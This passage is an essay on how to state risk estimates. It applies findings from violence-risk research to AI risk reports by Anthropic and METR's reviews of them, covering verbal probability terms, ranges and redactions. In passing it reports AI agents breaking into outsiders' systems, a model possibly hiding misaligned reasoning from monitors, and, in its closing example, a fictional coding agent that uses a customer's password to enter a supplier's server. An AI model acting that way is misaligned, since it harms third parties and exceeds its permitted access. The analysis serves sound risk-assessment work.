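Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied American clinicians who assess people for courts. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of patients' cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving the hospital.

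In one comparison, clinicians decided whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. Some read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would be violent, and 41% of them refused. Others read that patients like him had a 20% chance of being violent, and only 21% refused. The two statements mean the same thing, but Slovic and colleagues think "20 out of 100" is more frightening because it makes readers picture the violent patients.

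If so, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists and found such effects mainly among those who worked in forensic facilities. Reports on AI incidents are full of vivid detail, such as fake identities and a stranger under pressure. Readers need those facts, but an assessor should state the risk estimate separately from the description of the incident.

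The format also affects the estimate itself. Clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale let them distinguish between small ones, and teaching them how to make such judgments didn't remove the effect. On a scale with steps of 10%, for example, someone who thinks the risk is 3% has to choose between 0 and 10%. People who assess AI systems often deal with far smaller probabilities, so they need a scale that includes one in a thousand and one in a million.

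The way a risk is worded can also change the decision. In a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, people acting as judges were more willing to commit a patient described as having a 26% chance of being violent than one described as having a 74% chance of not being violent. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* concludes that experts should use more than one format and give an objective estimate together with a plan for managing the risk, because jurors may otherwise overestimate it.

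An assessor of AI has even more room to influence readers. The agent in the earlier example, which customers started 10 million times a day, broke into about three outside systems a day, but 99.99997% of its runs involved no break-in. A company that wanted to reassure people would choose the percentage and a critic would choose the daily count, so a fair verdict gives both figures.

### What readers take "low" to mean

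Many clinicians avoid numbers altogether. In surveys by the psychologist Kirk Heilbrun and colleagues, some said that research didn't justify precise figures. Judges in a 2006 survey by Kwartner, Lyons and Boccaccini also tended to favour categories such as low, moderate and high.

Readers disagree about what the risk categories mean, as Zoe Hilton and colleagues found in 2008 when they questioned 60 forensic clinicians, who write and read risk reports. Intelligence analysts had run into the same problem decades earlier. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

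Some organisations now define their words for probability, but their definitions differ. In American intelligence reports "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for 0 to 33%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's wording in 24 countries and found that readers came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words.

Neither definition fits Anthropic's statement that the behaviours in its security incidents are "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". If 20% of ordinary runs involved such behaviour, nobody would call the product safe. But if Anthropic meant that probably no case would occur among all its customers in a year, it was making a very strong claim. When applied to software, "unlikely" means little unless the assessor says how many runs it covers.

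Verbal estimates are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists in its contents the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The four supporting claims beneath it use weaker terms, two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they don't all share the same weakness, but a reader can't check from the wording alone whether these four claims justify "very unlikely".

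### Categories, percentages and conditions

A category also mixes an estimate with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. An assessor who reports a 3% chance of a break-in leaves that decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

A range is a good way to state the risk because it addresses the usual objection to percentages, that they look more precise than the evidence. "Between 1% and 20%" shows the assessor's uncertainty more clearly than "moderate" does. It is also easier to score later, provided the assessor says how often the truth should fall inside such ranges.

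The main alternative is a conditional statement, such as "if this agent is stuck, online and unsupervised for hours, it will often attack outsiders". In 2000 Heilbrun and colleagues asked experts to rate six ways of reporting violence risk across eight imaginary cases. They rated highest the reports that identified a person's risk factors and recommended ways to reduce them. A conditional statement provides much of this information by telling the reader what to prevent. With AI, another team can also re-create the condition and test whether the statement is true.

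But a conditional statement leaves out how often the condition arises. A reader could take the one above as a reason to withdraw the agent, or dismiss it as describing a situation that never occurs. The assessor can prevent this by also reporting the two rates from the earlier formula, how often the condition arises and how often harm follows. A customer whose agents rarely get stuck can then replace the first rate with one that fits its own use.

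A sensible verdict starts with a probability and its range, then states the condition the probability depends on. If the organisation requires a category, the assessor can add one with its numerical definition beside it.

### Verdicts on Claude

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and METR's reviews of those reports, are among the most detailed published verdicts on AI systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

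The verdict is fairly specific about the harm. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report considered nine routes to catastrophe, including hidden flaws in code and tampering with the training data of later models. But the verdict gives no end date for "later", and "not fully negligible" rules out little except a risk of zero.

METR's review is a good example of how to record dissent. METR rated the reasoning and evidence for each main claim and recorded whether it agreed. It accepted the overall conclusion but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three key claims supporting it. One was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to write down some kinds of misaligned reasoning. METR also graded each disagreement by whether it threatened the conclusion. The final version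 listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, none of which threatened it. One minor issue was that Anthropic hadn't made clear which pieces of evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion.

METR was less careful with its own terms, calling the sabotage risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its conclusions. The inconsistency hardly mattered in 2025, but in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most coverage led with this change. The outlet thought the filter failure was more serious.

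Anthropic's rating for automated research and development, the risk from AI that does R&D itself, stayed at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, finds "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating, because models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests. A one-word rating can't express both how likely a harm is and how sure the assessor is, so readers who followed only the ratings would have missed the loss of confidence.

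METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Readers can therefore see which evidence the verdict depends on. That kind of evidence is risky to rely on because incidents can go unnoticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's machine during a test in January, and nobody noticed until August. METR was writing about public use, so the discovery doesn't refute its statement. Still, "no known incidents" would have been safer wording, with a note on how thoroughly anyone had looked for them.

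The most informative of these verdicts comes from the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

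The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating itself. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict could no longer hold after the next release. Someone who read only that METR agreed with the "low" rating wouldn't learn the reason for it.

The table compares four of these verdicts with the five parts of an answerable risk question.

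| Verdict | Harm | Setting | Period | Likelihood | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Contributing to a catastrophe, by nine routes | Use inside and outside Anthropic | Missing | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | Described |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Catastrophe that misaligned actions substantially enable | Vague | Missing | "Very low but not negligible" | Security and monitoring |
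| Claude's security incidents, September 2026 | Behaviours rather than a harm | Ordinary use, with no instruction to attack | Missing | "Unlikely" | Named as an extra layer |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Catastrophe | High-stakes settings | Models as of July, with no end date | "Low" | Judged less important than limited capability |

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This addition is useful because a developer can act on a threshold crossing even if it disputes what "low" means. However, the review came out almost four months after the date it covers, and readers probably wanted to know about the models in use by then.

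None of the four verdicts in the table includes a future time period or a numerical likelihood. Cotra wrote in September that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could cleanly verify. Any figure for the risk of catastrophe would be a judgment, because nobody has data on catastrophes that AI has caused. "Very low" is a judgment too, but a range such as one in 10,000 to one in 100 over the next year would at least let readers see when two experts disagree. Companies have less excuse for leaving out figures on break-ins, because developers can count runs, rerun the situation and measure what their filters stop.

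### The first days

Developers have to say something before this work is finished, because victims need to know at once and other companies may be running the same faulty test. At that stage investigators usually have little beyond logs and transcripts. From these they can establish what the system did, which version did it, whom it affected and what the developer has since switched off, but rarely why it happened or how often it would happen again.

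Anthropic's July statement went further, and told readers what Claude appeared to have believed. In September Anthropic explained that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the analysis behind that claim. Words such as "appeared" hadn't helped much, because they didn't tell readers what was still missing. Anthropic could have written this instead:

> Claude wrote that these systems were simulated. We have not yet tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

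Both sentences were true in July, and the later tests would have added to them without contradicting them.

People may keep relying on an early explanation after the developer has corrected it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. A legislator who read the original letter may never see a correction on a company's website, so the developer should send the correction to everyone who received the first version.

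The public correction came in stages. On 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. A summary near the beginning of the September assessment then identified the July claim and explained what had been wrong with it.

Anthropic handled the newly found fourth incident better from the start. It said this incident was no more severe than the others, but called that a "preliminary assessment" because it had found the incident recently and hadn't studied it in depth. It also named METR as the outside team that would investigate all four incidents, under an agreement that ran for an initial eight weeks. Readers could therefore tell how much weight to give the finding and roughly when to expect a better one.

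After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR published a second review beside the first, which lets readers see what changed. METR recommended the first review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it.

Investigators should also disclose in early statements how much of the evidence they have seen. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings in the Hugging Face inquiry emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. The AI agents that read the transcripts also expressed too much confidence in their conclusions, so investigators shouldn't copy "clearly" or "certainly" from a model's analysis into their own.

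Someone still has to decide on the first day whether to leave the system running, and "we don't know yet" isn't much help. Investigators can give a deliberately wide estimate, such as "we can't rule out that this happens in one in ten similar runs", and say when they will replace it. That estimate may be enough to justify a short pause.

### What to withhold

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help someone repeat an attack and information that identifies victims. Developers also withhold commercial secrets. In 2025 METR assessed Anthropic's redactions to a report. It asked what they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR thought the redactions were justified.

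METR asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted passage, on how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, but kept the figure private. This is often a workable compromise, because readers who can't check the figure still know that the conclusion depends on it and who has seen it.

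The approach works less well when most of the important evidence is secret. In its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that warning, readers might assume that anyone who saw the evidence would reach the same conclusion.

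A redaction notice should also indicate whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, absent from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Writing "The examples we have withheld make the monitoring look weaker", rather than just "We have withheld some examples", would warn readers without revealing anything a hacker or competitor could use.

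Developers can sometimes publish more than they expect to. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Developers should almost never keep the estimate, its range or any dissent secret, since none of these helps anyone carry out an attack.

### A model verdict

The following verdict concerns an invented coding agent called Tern 3.

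> On 12 April, a Tern 3 agent that couldn't finish a job used a password from a customer's files to enter a supplier's server. We estimate an 18% chance (range 5% to 54%) of at least one more break-in to an outsider's computer over the next 90 days, across 5,000 overnight jobs, and an 82% chance of none. About two jobs in 1,000 leave the agent stuck with a password in reach. It broke in during four of 200 reruns of that situation. We assume that the agent has internet access and that the current filter and live monitoring stay on. One of our four assessors estimates less than 5%, because the agent often suspected that the reruns were simulated. Removing passwords would lower our estimate. A new model, a weaker filter or another break-in would require a new estimate. We have withheld the supplier's name and the method, which don't affect the estimate. This verdict is provisional until an outside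 team repeats the reruns in June.

The harm is defined narrowly enough for anyone to count. If it were broader, such as "unsafe behaviour", the assessors could claim success or failure afterwards by changing the definition. Similarly, the measured accuracy of violence predictions rose when researchers counted more kinds of crime.

The verdict gives both the chance of harm and the chance of no harm, because Scurich and John's judges reacted to whichever one they saw. It gives the grounds as counts, which are easier to picture and check. Readers can also recalculate the estimate. The assessors expect 5,000 × 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.2 break-ins, so the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or 18%.

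The range comes from the size of the samples. Suppose the assessors found 20 risky jobs among 10,000 past ones. The true rate is then probably between 0.13% and 0.31%, by the confidence interval formula given earlier for the VRAG. Four break-ins in 200 reruns suggest a rate between 0.8% and 5%. Combining the two lower figures gives a 5% chance of a break-in, and combining the two higher figures gives 54%. The two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction, so the range is a cautious allowance for sampling error. It doesn't allow for unrealistic reruns, so the verdict needs to include the reason for the dissent as well as its number.

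The verdict includes the safeguards and the conditions for a new verdict because a change of model or filter can make an old estimate worthless. The June date makes readers less likely to treat a provisional finding as final, and the note on withheld details lets them judge whether the secrecy matters.

The verdict gives a range of probabilities without labelling the risk low, moderate or high, or recommending that the agent be withdrawn. If the developer thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold for acting is 5%. Almost the whole range is above that threshold, but the dissenting assessor's estimate is below it. The assessors would disagree about a disruptive measure such as withdrawal, but keeping passwords away from the agent is so little trouble that both sides could support it.
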